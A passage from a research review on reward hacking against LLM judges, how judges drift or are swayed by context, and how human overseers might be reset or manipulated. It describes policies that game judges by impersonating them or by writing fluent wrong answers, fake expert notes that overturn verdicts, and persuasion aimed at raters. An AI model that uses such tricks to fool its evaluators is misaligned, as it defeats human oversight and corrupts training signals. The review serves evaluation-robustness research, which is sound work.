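All the exploitation happened on hard problems. The training algorithm compares eight answers to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. When most honest attempts fail, an undeserved reward is well above that average. Undeserved rewards had about 2.6 times as much influence on hard problems as on easy ones.

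### Small policies against frozen judges

A policy can also exploit a judge's ordinary mistakes. Wang trained two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, on school-level maths word problems from GSM8K. Frozen judges from several model families supplied the reward. Each judge was given the problem and the proposed solution, but not the reference answer, and assessed whether the solution was correct.

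Wang measured the depth of hacking by how many more wrong answers the judge accepted than at the start, as a share of the greatest possible increase. If FPR is the share of wrong answers accepted and FPR₀ is its starting value, the depth is

*h* = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀).

A judge that goes from accepting 20% of wrong answers to accepting 60% has a depth of 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. The table compares the weakest Qwen2.5 judge with the strongest. It gives acceptance and accuracy on problems outside the training set, before training and after 150 steps, and depth averaged over steps 101 to 150.

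| Policy | Judge | Answers accepted | True accuracy | Depth of hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% | 0.98 |
| 0.5B | 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 0.37 |
| 1.5B | 1.5B | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% | 0.97 |
| 1.5B | 7B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% | 0.41 |

The weakest judge ended up accepting almost everything while both policies got worse. The 7B judge prevented that decline, but its acceptance rate still rose by 11 or 12 points with no improvement in the answers. In one solution it accepted, the policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Most of the accepted wrong answers that Wang examined were similarly fluent, usually with a faulty plan or an arithmetic slip.

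A small model might fail to learn from any reward, so flat accuracy alone does not prove that the judge's reward was the cause. Wang repeated the training with a gold reward, given only for correct answers. The 1.5B policy gained 5.4 percentage points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so its failure to improve under the judges was due to their rewards. The 0.5B policy gained only 2.2 points, and the interval included zero. Its flat accuracy may reflect its own limits or the short training.

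Accuracy during training could have misled observers. It rose at first in 11 of the 12 combinations of policy and judge, but average accuracy on new problems never gained more than four percentage points in any combination and fell sharply under the weakest judges. Wang checked four of the rising cases and found that most of the increase came from the policy more often sampling answers it already favoured.

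Policies tended to hack judges less deeply when the judges started out better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Within each model family, policies also hacked the larger judge less deeply. But size predicted hacking depth poorly across families. Against judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the 0.5B policy reached a depth of 0.37 for the Qwen judge, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo.

The study covers only 12 combinations, with two to four runs in each, and no policy had more than 1.5 billion parameters. The judges answered in a single word and might do better if they reasoned first. The automatic answer checker mislabelled some correct answers as wrong. Correcting for this lowers the depth for the 1.5B policy and the 7B judge from 0.41 to 0.37.

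### Strengthening a frozen judge with debate

A frozen judge can make better decisions if it has better information. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested one way to provide it, a debate in which a critic attacks each solution before the judge rules on it. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The tasks were competition-style maths problems, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

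Without a critic, the policy's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The policy learned to add comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge's weights and instructions had not changed, but the policy had found inputs it handled badly and was exploiting them.

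In the debate version, one model writes a solution as "Alice" and a critique as "Bob". The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice earns *r*, the share of votes in her favor, and Bob earns 1 − *r*, so Bob gains by exposing her mistakes. Training can make Bob better at finding flaws as Alice changes, while the judge carries nothing over from one debate to the next. Co-training the critic seems to matter, since preliminary runs with a frozen critic did no better than training without a critic.

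Peak accuracy was 72.6% without debate, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% when the policy trained on the correct answers. Debate recovered about 45% of the gap, but that is only two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues put more weight on accuracy staying near its peak. In tasks with no answer key, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they can't rely on stopping training in time.

The comparison pools three runs without debate and four with it. The debate runs also used a quarter of the learning rate and spent only half of each batch training Alice's solutions. Part of the delay in hacking may therefore come from slower training.

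In early experiments without a word limit, critiques from Bob, the critic, grew longer until they won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for length, and accuracy collapsed. The researchers restored the balance by limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words, depending on the run. Bob's critiques still used bold type, capital letters and claims of catastrophic errors to sway the judge. The limit may also leave too little room to explain a subtle flaw properly.

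A weaker judge was easier for both sides to mislead. When the researchers turned off the judge's reasoning and kept its replies under fifty words, Bob invented quotations and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice rebut Bob brought accuracy almost back to that of ordinary debate with the standard judge.

### Will a policy exploit any fixed evaluator?

Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report that a single policy learned to hack the LLM judge in every setup they tried. They hypothesise that strong optimisation will find and exploit flaws in "any fixed provider of reward, no matter how intelligent", unless training includes something that prevents it.

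Wang also found that every judge came to accept more wrong answers. Even a judge with about 15 times as many parameters as the policy went from accepting 16% of them to 47%. Using several judges is not a reliable defence either. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a policy to satisfy three judges at once. The share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while true accuracy stayed the same.

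The experiments by Lyu and colleagues include some apparent exceptions. One judge, a small model built to compare answers with a reference, was not exploited in any 300-step run. No judge was exploited on easy problems, and policies without planted tricks did not exploit their judges. But the researchers looked for only 14 known kinds of trick and could have missed others. The judges were also given the reference answer, which makes a fluent wrong solution easier to reject.

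The DeepMind run that trained on correct answers also had a fixed source of reward, an answer checker. But its reward was also its accuracy measure, so the run could not have revealed a gap between the two and does not count as another exception. A policy that reached correct answers through bad reasoning would have scored well on both.

The evidence supports a narrower claim, that policies often exploit frozen language models that judge difficult maths without a reference answer. It does not establish the hypothesis's claim about intelligence, because none of these experiments used a frontier model as the judge. The hypothesis is also hard to refute, since a judge that withstands 300 steps might fail after 3,000. It is easier to test how much optimisation a particular judge can withstand, and the studies broadly agree that stronger judges withstand more. Larger judges in the same family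 limited the depth of hacking in Wang's experiments, and weakening the judge sped up hacking in DeepMind's.

### Frozen judges go stale

A frozen judge can become less accurate even when nothing is optimising against it. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to the same problem. They trained some judges on answers from older models, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of Olympiad-style maths problems on a single attempt, and others on answers from newer models, which solved 42% to 50%.

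The researchers trained three judge models with three methods each. In all nine cases, the judge trained on older answers did worse on newer ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Even if newer models' answers are harder to judge, that doesn't explain the whole pattern, because in eight of the nine cases, judges trained on newer answers did better on those than on older ones. Retraining on newer answers also improved accuracy on them in every case, by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

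Staleness differs from drift because the judge's standards have not changed. Old anchor items would not reveal staleness, since the judge would keep giving them the same grades. To detect it, developers need newly labelled outputs from the models the judge currently grades. They may need new labels even within a single long training run, because the policy's answers can become very different from those the judge learned on.

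Almost every judge also did worse on questions it had not been trained on, in one case by 10.2 points. All these results concern judges fine-tuned on a particular set of answers, so the accuracy of a general-purpose model that follows a grading prompt may change differently over time.

Singh and colleagues also tried updating an old judge on newer answers instead of training a new one from scratch. Across three judge models, this reduced the drop on newer answers from 1.6–5.5 points to 0.4–2.9 points. The labels came from known correct answers, which kept the judge's own mistakes out of its new training data. Retraining on less reliable labels carries the risks of iterated retraining.

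Replacing a judge trained on older answers with one trained only on newer answers lowered accuracy on the older answers by at most 3.3 points, and in some cases raised it.

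## Fresh contexts for LLM judges

Freezing a judge's weights does not stop its conversation history, notes and retrieved cases from changing. Fresh-context grading removes the conversation history by opening a new session for each item.

### What a reset clears

Suppose a judge grades 100 essays. If it opens a new session for each essay, it grades the 57th as if it were the first. If it opens a new session for each batch of 20, it grades the 57th with the 16 earlier essays in that batch and their marks in view. If it grades all 100 in one session, it has the previous 56 essays and their marks in view.

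Choosing when to reset a judge is harder when it grades an agent, whose output may run to several hundred steps. To score step 40, the judge may need to know that it undid step 12, and a reset after every step would remove that information. Owners can instead reset the judge after each episode, or complete attempt at a task. The judge then sees the whole attempt and nothing from earlier ones, although strong early steps can still affect how it scores later steps.

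Ending a session clears only the conversation. You et al. distinguish the conversation from two kinds of memory that can outlast it. A judge may keep artifacts, such as document pages or test reports, to reopen later. It may also keep experience, such as a pool of past failures, to consult on new cases. To clear these as well, the owners have to start every session from the same saved copy of the judge's files, a reset that has no equivalent for human overseers.

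### Earlier verdicts in the same conversation

Temkit's comparison of clean conversations with lopsided histories shows how much earlier verdicts matter. It used 84,088 calls to twelve models from five providers, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models answered yes-or-no questions on 63 test items, judging whether code was ready for production, a forum comment was appropriate or a meal was healthy. Some histories were mostly "yes", some mostly "no" and some evenly split. All the earlier answers were accurate, even in the lopsided histories.

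On average, history changed the rate of a given verdict by about five percentage points, and the effect was statistically significant in ten of the twelve models. Mostly "no" histories had a stronger effect than mostly "yes" ones, moving the rate on the same items by an average of 16.9 points, regardless of direction, compared with 11.1. These figures are larger than five points partly because shifts in opposite directions don't cancel, and partly because they include random variation between runs.

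The direction of the effect is less clear than its size. Temkit describes it as a pull toward the history's majority answer. But by the paper's formula, the scores mean "yes" became more common after all three kinds of history, including the mostly "no" one. Some of the paper's examples also show a shift toward "yes". GPT-4.1 Nano rejected five borderline comments in all ten clean runs, but accepted them in all ten runs after a mostly "no" history.

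History shifted a model's verdicts most on items where the model was uncertain. The average shift was 4.1 points on items where the model had given the same answer in every clean run, and 13.5 points on items where its answers were most divided.

If a judge accepts 500 of 1,000 of these borderline items in clean sessions, a shift of 13.5 points would change the total by 135, to either 635 or 365. Chance alone would typically move the total by only about 16. Many individual verdicts would also change on a second clean reading, since two readings of an evenly balanced item disagree half the time. Unlike the shift from a shared history, those changes would mostly cancel across 1,000 items.

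Five earlier questions shifted the verdicts about as much as fifty, and Temkit did not test fewer than five. In a separate test on two models, five lopsided answers had the same effect whether they came at the start of a 50-question history, at the end or spread throughout. Resetting the judge after every ten items may therefore help much less than resetting it after each one. The plateau may not hold for every model, though. Temkit also measured the probability of "yes" directly, and in Llama 3.2 3B this probability kept rising between 5 and 50 questions, by 4 points after mostly "no" histories and 13 points after mostly "yes" ones.

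Most of the effect seems to come from earlier judgments rather than the length of the conversation. Temkit replaced 50 evenly split judgments with 50 factual questions, such as the capital of France, and retested two models on code review. The average shift fell from 30 points to 5 in GPT-4.1 Nano, and from 45 to 18 in Llama 3.2 3B.

About 7% of responses contained no clear "yes" or "no", and Temkit left them out. These responses were more common in clean sessions (9.7%) than after a history (6.3% to 7.4%), so omitting them could distort the comparison. Temkit therefore recalculated the result twice, first giving every missing answer the value that would shrink the effect most, then the value that would enlarge it most. The standardised effect, which is the average shift divided by the spread of the shifts, was 0.17 in the main analysis and 0.03 and 0.32 in the recalculations. Both extremes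 are unlikely, because every unclear response would have to shift the effect in the same direction.

Mixing good and bad items in a batch is cheaper than opening a new session for each item, but does not fully replace it. Temkit had three models grade all 21 items from each area in one conversation, with their earlier verdicts kept in the history. When good and bad items alternated, the verdicts showed no trend across the batch, but they still differed from those given in fresh sessions by 11.6 points on average. If fresh sessions are too expensive to use for every item, Temkit suggests reserving them for items where the judge is uncertain.

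### Influences that arrive with the item

A new session cannot remove an influence that is in the material being judged, such as a prior score for the same output. A pipeline may attach such a score when it sends a revised draft back for grading. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, 2026) tested the effect of prior scores on eight judges, using 20 fixed texts. The judges scored each text from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4. In one condition, the prompt also said that the text was a revision and gave an attempt number and a prior score. The prior score was a random number below the pass mark, so it carried no information about the text.

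Across 185,271 usable responses, seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when they saw a prior score and an attempt number. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell by 0.71 points on average, and its pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. For GPT-4.1, the drops were 0.41 points and 14 percentage points. Llama 3.3 70B's scores barely changed, and Llama 3.1 8B showed no clear change. The value of the prior score sometimes made little difference. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's most likely score fell from 5 to 4 whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9. The experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the prior score from that of the attempt number.

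Seeing an earlier verdict can also make a judge less accurate. Kapetanovic and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to recheck 222 messages that a classifier had mislabelled in a real compliance system. It corrected 21.6% of them when it did not see the old label, but only 11.3% when it did. Warning the judge to ignore such information had mixed results. In a test on one summary, the warning did not reduce the shift in scores, and asking for step-by-step reasoning made the shift larger. On compliance messages that the classifier had labelled correctly, showing GPT-4.1 a wrong label cut its accuracy by 7.8 points, and the warning removed that average loss.

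Every judgment in this study was already a separate call. A new session helps if the prior score is in an old conversation, but not if the pipeline copies the score into each new prompt. In that case, the direct remedy is to leave the score out of the prompt.

Other agents' answers pose a similar problem when a judge grades one member of a team. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had an agent answer a question, read statements that the researchers attributed to six named people, and answer again. Six judges then rated the same final answer with and without those statements in view. The questions came from three benchmarks, and two of the judges covered only one.

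The judges reacted in opposite directions. Mistral 7B tended to rate an answer higher when the six people were all correct and lower when they were all wrong. Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 mini did the reverse. An average across these judges could show almost no effect even though most of them had changed their ratings. The agent also endorsed the false claim more often after reading six people who supported it. A team that shows its judge the discussion therefore can't tell how much of a change in ratings comes from the answer and how much from the judge's reaction to the discussion.

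Hiding the discussion removes its influence on the judge but may also remove useful information. Without an answer key, the judges rated only 73% of known-correct answers highly, compared with 98% with one. Guerra and colleagues suggest that a judge could rate the answer blind first, then report whether the discussion changes its rating.

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges that gather their own evidence resist misleading hints. The four judges could run code, query databases and inspect files, and they assessed agents' work on five sets of tasks. The researchers ran each judge three times on an item and took the majority verdict. They then added a sentence claiming that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite verdict, and ran the judge three more times.

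This sentence led judges to reverse up to 40% of their correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the tasks. In one case, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved successfully, then failed the work anyway. In 67% to 75% of the two Claude judges' harmful reversals, the judge likewise reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the supposed expert. The two open-weight judges more often stopped investigating early or invented evidence. Even a hedged remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about one in ten correct verdicts.

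The Claude judges also reversed correct verdicts more often when they investigated for longer. Longer investigation may not have caused the reversals, since difficult cases may both take longer and lead to more reversals. But the result gives little reason to think that telling a judge to investigate further would solve the problem.

Brown and colleagues tried four safeguards with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The note always contradicted the judge's original verdict, so it was correct whenever the judge had been wrong. A safeguard could therefore also block useful corrections.

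| Safeguard | Correct verdicts that the note overturned | Wrong verdicts that the note corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| Instruction not to defer to prior reviews | 5% | 12% |
| Grading advice based on the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Requirement to cite evidence for each criterion | 16% | 19% |
| Second check of "fail" verdicts | 16% | 29% |

The instruction not to defer prevented the most harm, but also more than half of the corrections. That loss is less serious than it seems, since only about a third of the corrections came from better investigation. The researchers wrote the instruction knowing what kind of note the judge would see, so it might work less well against other hints.

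A fresh session that searches the same store will load the same retrieved cases again, even though they come from outside the item being judged. Yao and colleagues studied 65 close calls. Changing the recorded decisions on three near-copies of a request from "deny" to "approve" raised approvals by 39 points in DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 28 in Claude Haiku 5.5 and 11 in Claude Sonnet 5.5. When the cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy, the effect on DeepSeek fell to 6 points, too small to distinguish from zero. A warning that the records might be wrong reduced the 39-point effect on DeepSeek to 22 points.

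Showing a model past decisions can raise or lower its agreement with human annotators. Compared with seeing no past cases, DeepSeek agreed with the annotators 20.5 points more often when all three past decisions matched their answer to the new request, and 18.6 points less often when all three contradicted it. Even correctly labelled cases, chosen by a search from a store, lowered agreement for stronger models, by 19.7 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 15.4 points for GPT-6.1 Sol. These comparisons cover only 39 requests, and the models were deciding customers' claims, not grading AI outputs.

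### The case for memory

Some judging tasks are too long to do without memory. A judge that follows an agent through a long series of screens may need a summary of the earlier ones, because the full record won't fit in its context window. A judge that inspects a large document can save the relevant pages instead of searching for them again. You et al. describe systems of both kinds. A reset after each episode doesn't interfere with these uses, because the judge needs the material only until it finishes the case.

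With memory across cases, a judge could also look up how it treated a similar answer last week, apply the same standard today, and learn from its failures. The survey describes a fact-checking audit that collects cases with poor results and uses them to revise later tests, and a system for critiquing answers about tables that adds new error types to its templates. However, the survey presents consistency and learning across cases mainly as aims for future work, and warns that memory can preserve mistakes and outdated judgments. In one early agentic judge, the memory component seemed to add little and may have spread errors.

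A study of agents in other jobs suggests how this could go wrong. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave agents working as office assistants a growing history of harmless work at a medical practice, a university registrar and the energy company Enron. Counting mistakes over time would have been misleading, because violations in the Enron emails rose even for an assistant without memory. The emails became more sensitive as the company approached collapse.

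The researchers therefore froze a copy of the memory after every 200 interactions and tested it on the same 40 requests, much as anchor items are used to test a judge. They counted a violation only if the assistant behaved unsafely with memory but safely without it, and if they could trace the unsafe content to the memory. The violation rate generally rose as the history grew. In the medical and university settings, it reached 30% to 50% for several designs that searched widely through old material, but stayed at about 10% to 20% for a design that kept only recent material. Shuffling the history did not remove the upward trend, so the main cause was the memory's contents rather than their order.

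Summaries also created errors. In one example, an assistant combined two employees' severance payments, £15,000 and £25,000, into a general range. It then told a third employee to expect £20,000, a figure in neither source. A judge that condensed its past rulings into general rules could make a similar mistake.

The researchers stress-tested the agents with requests that had already caused a violation in a pilot run. Randomly chosen requests showed the same trend at lower rates. None of the agents were judges, so the percentages don't carry over to grading. But the comparison between designs suggests that if a judge needs memory, a short, recent record is safer than a searchable archive of everything it has graded.

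### Repeated tricks and patterns across items

Starting an LLM judge with a fresh context each time prevents lasting corruption, but the same trick can keep working because the judge retains no memory of earlier attempts. Suppose that adding "I checked this with a second method" makes the judge accept a wrong answer 60% of the time. Over 1,000 uses, the phrase will succeed about 600 times, and the last use is as likely to work as the first.

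A reset judge cannot notice patterns across items either. If forty students hand in the same essay, it may rate every copy as original. In DeepMind's debate experiment, some answers impersonated the judge. Anyone who compared a few dozen of them would have seen the pattern, but the judge assessed each answer separately.

Giving the judge a memory would not necessarily fix this. If it accepts a trick once and stores that verdict, it may retrieve the verdict as a precedent in later sessions. It would then become more likely to accept the trick, as DeepSeek did when Yao and colleagues gave it mislabelled cases. Memory is more likely to help if someone reviews what enters it.

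Owners can also look for patterns without giving the judge a memory. A separate program could compare the answers in a batch and flag phrases that are becoming common among the accepted ones. It could also track the acceptance rate, which Temkit recommends as a check for drift. A trick will keep working until the owners confirm it and add a warning to the judge's instructions, after which they can freeze the new version.

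### Ordinary history and optimisation

None of these experiments trained a policy against the judge whose context they changed. The researchers supplied most of the earlier verdicts, prior scores, peer statements and expert notes themselves. The results show that ordinary context can contaminate a judgment, but they are not evidence that optimisation corrupts judges.

Some evidence comes from training, but it points to exploitation at least as much as to corruption. Brown and colleagues cite *The Verification Horizon* (2026) for the finding that agentic verifiers become less robust as a policy optimises against them. A verifier that never changed could show the same decline if the policy was finding its existing errors. The impersonation in DeepMind's experiment was exploitation, because that judge carried nothing from one answer to the next.

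If training credits each answer with the scores of later answers, it could reward a policy for making a judge more lenient during a shared conversation, as with the chatbot that flatters a human rater. If the judge instead starts a new session for each answer and loads no notes or cases from earlier sessions, an answer can't affect later verdicts through the judge's context, no matter how training assigns credit.

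## Resetting and rotating human judges

Nobody can reset a person like an LLM judge, but several thought experiments imagine human oversight if somebody could. They are a useful place to start, because any problem that a perfect reset does not fix will also remain under the cruder measures available for real raters.

### An overseer with a saved state

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers software models of particular people's brains that are detailed enough to behave as those people do. No such emulation of a human exists yet. If one did, its owner could save it while it was rested and alert, start a copy from that save for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards.

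The same procedure could keep an overseer's loyalties stable. Testers could give the saved version psychological tests, put it in staged situations, and inspect its software directly. Every copy would begin with the motives the testers had examined. Experience might change a copy's values, so each one would work only briefly before a fresh copy replaced it.

Shulman applies this to a treaty between two states that distrust each other. Joint teams of emulations from both sides would watch for violations, and any member could raise the alarm. Messages would have to be short and public to prevent coded communication. The teams would also return to their saved states at regular intervals, so a country could let them in without fearing that they would later use what they had learned against it. The reset thus protects the country's secrets as well as the monitors' values. Shulman adds that officials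 who never change could uphold either a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny.

In a later thought experiment, an emulation of a scientist with Gandhi's ethics and Einstein's ability runs at very high speed, with the task of making the world safe. It is reset to its original state after every hour of its own time, and can leave its successor only a written book or library. Its values may still change within an hour, but they have far less opportunity to do so than over a thousand years.

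The book is a problem because it carries evaluator state across resets. Suppose each copy adds one page, and each page takes a minute to read. The 31st copy spends half its hour reading, and the 61st has no time left to work. Longer sessions or shorter summaries would help, but longer sessions give each copy more time to change, and summaries can introduce errors. A copy that came to resent the resets could also write down a plan for ending them, which every later copy would read.

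### Trees of human copies

A large group of copies could handle problems that are too long for one session. *Humans Consulting HCH*, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2018), describes an idealised version. HCH is a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". A person called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as he would if he had the machine. Asking it a question therefore amounts to asking a copy of Hugh, who can consult further copies, and so on.

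The arrangement works if each copy answers what it can and splits the rest into smaller questions, but not if every copy passes the question on unchanged. To grade a long report, Hugh might ask one copy whether the sources exist and another whether the arithmetic is right, then combine their answers. Christiano guessed that ten levels of copies, each working for a day and asking ten questions, could get roughly from knowing no calculus to understanding general relativity, though he noted that most people were less optimistic. Such a tree would take about 1.1 billion person-days, or three million years, of work.

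Nobody can simulate Hugh, so a practical version would train a model to predict what a person would say after consulting that same model. Christiano doubted that this version would be as capable as the underlying predictor. It might also settle on the wrong answers. A commenter on the post imagined a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. If every copy returned it, the system would still fit its definition. Christiano agreed that the definition allows more than one solution when questions can lead back to themselves, and that designers would have to rule out the bad ones.

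In the version without shared memory, known as weak HCH, each copy exists only long enough to answer one question. Different branches may prove the same result thousands of times because they can't see each other's work. Strong HCH lets copies talk to one another directly, return to a copy they consulted earlier, and read from and write to a shared store. This makes it easier to build a body of knowledge, such as the mathematics needed to design a rocket. But like a judge's stored verdicts, the shared store can pass one copy's mistake on to later copies.

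### One argument, ten copies

Having many copies of a person vote on a verdict protects well against random lapses. If each of ten copies has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, the chance that six or more go wrong together is about one in five billion. But the copies all start from the same state, so an argument that reliably persuades one of them to approve something harmful will persuade the other nine too. Against such an argument, ten fresh copies offer little more protection than one. Similarly, the same trick can keep fooling an LLM judge that starts each session afresh.

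Security amplification is the problem of making a group harder to attack than any of its members. The proposed solution is to divide the material so finely that no copy reads enough of it to be persuaded of anything dangerous. One version defines the complexity of a question *Q* as

*k*(*Q*) = −log *μ*(*Q*),

where *μ*(*Q*) is the probability that a well-meaning person who was generating questions at random would come up with *Q*. The hope is that the simplest question capable of corrupting a person is more complex than the pieces a group needs for its work. A rough early guess was that 100 million random questions would contain no attack on a careful, well-briefed overseer, but that 10³⁰ might. Nobody knew where between those figures the danger would begin.

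Dividing the material also prevents people from using knowledge that they can apply only to the whole. A fluent translator may recognise a good translation when reading the full sentence but be unable to state the rules behind it. Given isolated words, the translator can do little better than a dictionary. Judging whether an AI system has understood a request depends on similar unspoken knowledge about language and what people usually want. An overseer who sees only fragments may read them too literally without noticing. Using smaller pieces reduces the risk of corrupting the overseer but may leave out what the overseer needs to judge well.

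An AI system could also corrupt its overseers unintentionally. Human values developed in a narrow range of circumstances and may give almost random answers outside it. A system that sincerely tries to find out what people like best could offer them something even harder to resist than an addictive game. If people ask it for moral arguments, it might find ones that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Some researchers reply that people can reason explicitly and notice when their intuitions no longer apply. But this check sometimes fails against cults and conspiracy theories, which have only human effort behind them.

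Deliberate manipulation may also be easier to learn than defence against it. A manipulator can test whether the target has changed their mind, while a defender has to tell manipulation apart from useful information. Resetting the overseer after the session would undo a change to their values, but they would already have given their verdict.

### Flawed saves, lost experience and deletion

Resetting an overseer, like freezing a judge, preserves any flaw in the saved state. Shulman's tests would reveal only the flaws the testers thought to look for. The saved state may also become outdated. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* points out that an emulation made once would tend to drift away from the person it came from, and would have to keep studying that person to understand their goals. Regular resets would stop the emulation from drifting, but the two could still diverge because the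 original person would keep changing.

Resetting overseers also erases their experience, and experience can make people harder to fool. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that people who had resisted an LLM's deceptive persuasion complied much less with its later attempts. Stubbornness probably doesn't explain this, because it should have produced the same effect with human persuaders, and the researchers saw no such effect.

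Shulman's procedure allows a copy to learn what it needs before a new snapshot is taken. An owner could let an overseer study a month of failed attacks, then test the overseer again and save a new snapshot. That snapshot would hold the useful lessons along with anything else that had changed in the meantime, so its safety would depend on the second round of tests.

Deleting the copies may also be wrong. An overseer that resets every hour for a year of its own time goes through 8,760 copies, which some people would consider mass murder. Shulman cites a 2009 survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought the person dies. On views that emphasise psychological similarity, replacing an emulation with a copy made the night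 before might be no worse than forgetting an evening out. Other emulations might accept deletion for a cause, as a soldier accepts the risk of death. But Shulman also expects owners to select emulations for that willingness and strengthen it, which would make their consent hard to interpret.

### How long AI persuasion lasts

Experiments on AI persuasion give some idea of how long an influence on human raters takes to fade, although the participants were discussing politics or morals, not grading outputs.

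In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), UK adults discussed a political statement with an LLM for an average of nine minutes. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect on their opinions remained. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) contacted 2,782 people again 5 to 10 months after a conversation. The AI systems' effect on their agreement had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

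Some effects of chatbots on people's moral judgments barely fade over two weeks. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) compared a chatbot that stressed moral duties with one that stressed consequences, with about 60 people in each group. The shift toward duties weakened but stayed clearly above the starting level, and the shift toward consequences did not decline significantly. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) measured how far people's judgments moved in the direction a chatbot had argued. Its index rose from 0.087 just after the conversation to 0.158 two weeks later, but the index for a neutral chatbot also rose, so the gap between them widened only from 0.107 to 0.128. The two-week comparison covered only about 45 people.

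Lasting influence can be beneficial. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a study of 400 people, found that a reflective conversation with an AI system made participants more willing to accept that they might be wrong. Their advantage over the control group was as large after 14 days as on the first day. Wiping raters' memories, if it were possible, would erase beneficial changes like this one along with harmful ones.

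Raters read the same system's work for weeks, so single conversations are a poor model of their job. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to this. They built a chatbot platform for 3,160 people and randomly gave some of them an assistant that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the topic fit the conversation. After eight weeks, this group's views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. One openly persuasive conversation moved another group's views by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

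The hidden arguments were rare and short. Four in ten people in that group never came across the topic, and a typical mention was 54 words long, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Rarity explains only part of the gap in persuasion, because the estimated effect on those who did hear an argument was only 0.068. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings heard more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. In a separate test on the same platform, people were told to discuss social media with a chatbot that praised it. Their views shifted by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 of that shift remained three weeks later.

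These results are partly reassuring about human raters. Weeks of contact with a slanted system doesn't necessarily change people much, and a break of several months might remove most of any effect. But Velez and colleagues studied a chatbot instructed to be subtle, whereas training could reinforce whatever sways raters. Raters also can't avoid the outputs, because their job is to read them.

Raters may not notice when an output misleads them, either. In a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants were barely more likely to feel that their partner had lied when more of its claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). The researchers list influence over the people who audit AI systems as a possible danger. None of these experiments measured whether an AI system had changed how strictly people graded its later work, the effect that matters most here. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset of repeated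 persuasive conversations over four weeks, has a suitable structure for such a study but covers topics such as climate change and health misinformation.

### Drift in human ratings

Raters' standards also change when nobody is trying to persuade them. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), scientists rated research ideas in two waves, both of which included the same human-written idea as an anchor. On average, they rated its overall quality higher in the second wave. The AI-generated ideas they had read in the meantime may have shifted their sense of what was normal, but the study did not test this. Whether the rise was statistically significant depended on how the researchers treated outliers, but they still warn that one-time human ratings are "a moving target".

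A rater's standard can jump between working days and stay steady within each one. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) had two people label passages from research papers as annoying or not, with 80 hidden repeats each. One of them called 5.6% of the passages from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day. There was little sign of this change in the repeats, where the annotator gave the same label to 67 of the 80 and changed only two to "annoying". When the label is this rare, 80 repeats are too few to detect even a near-doubling of its rate.

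Human judges can also change within a session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) uses a dataset in which 2,571 crowd workers each labelled 200 images in order. Accuracy averaged 94.9%, but for some workers it changed considerably, and for one it changed abruptly. The researchers chose such workers to simulate drift, so their examples don't show how common it is. Recent items may also influence the next judgment. The *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026), a statistical model of human scoring, gives each rater a parameter for this effect. When the parameter is positive, the rater tends to mark more severely after a strong candidate.

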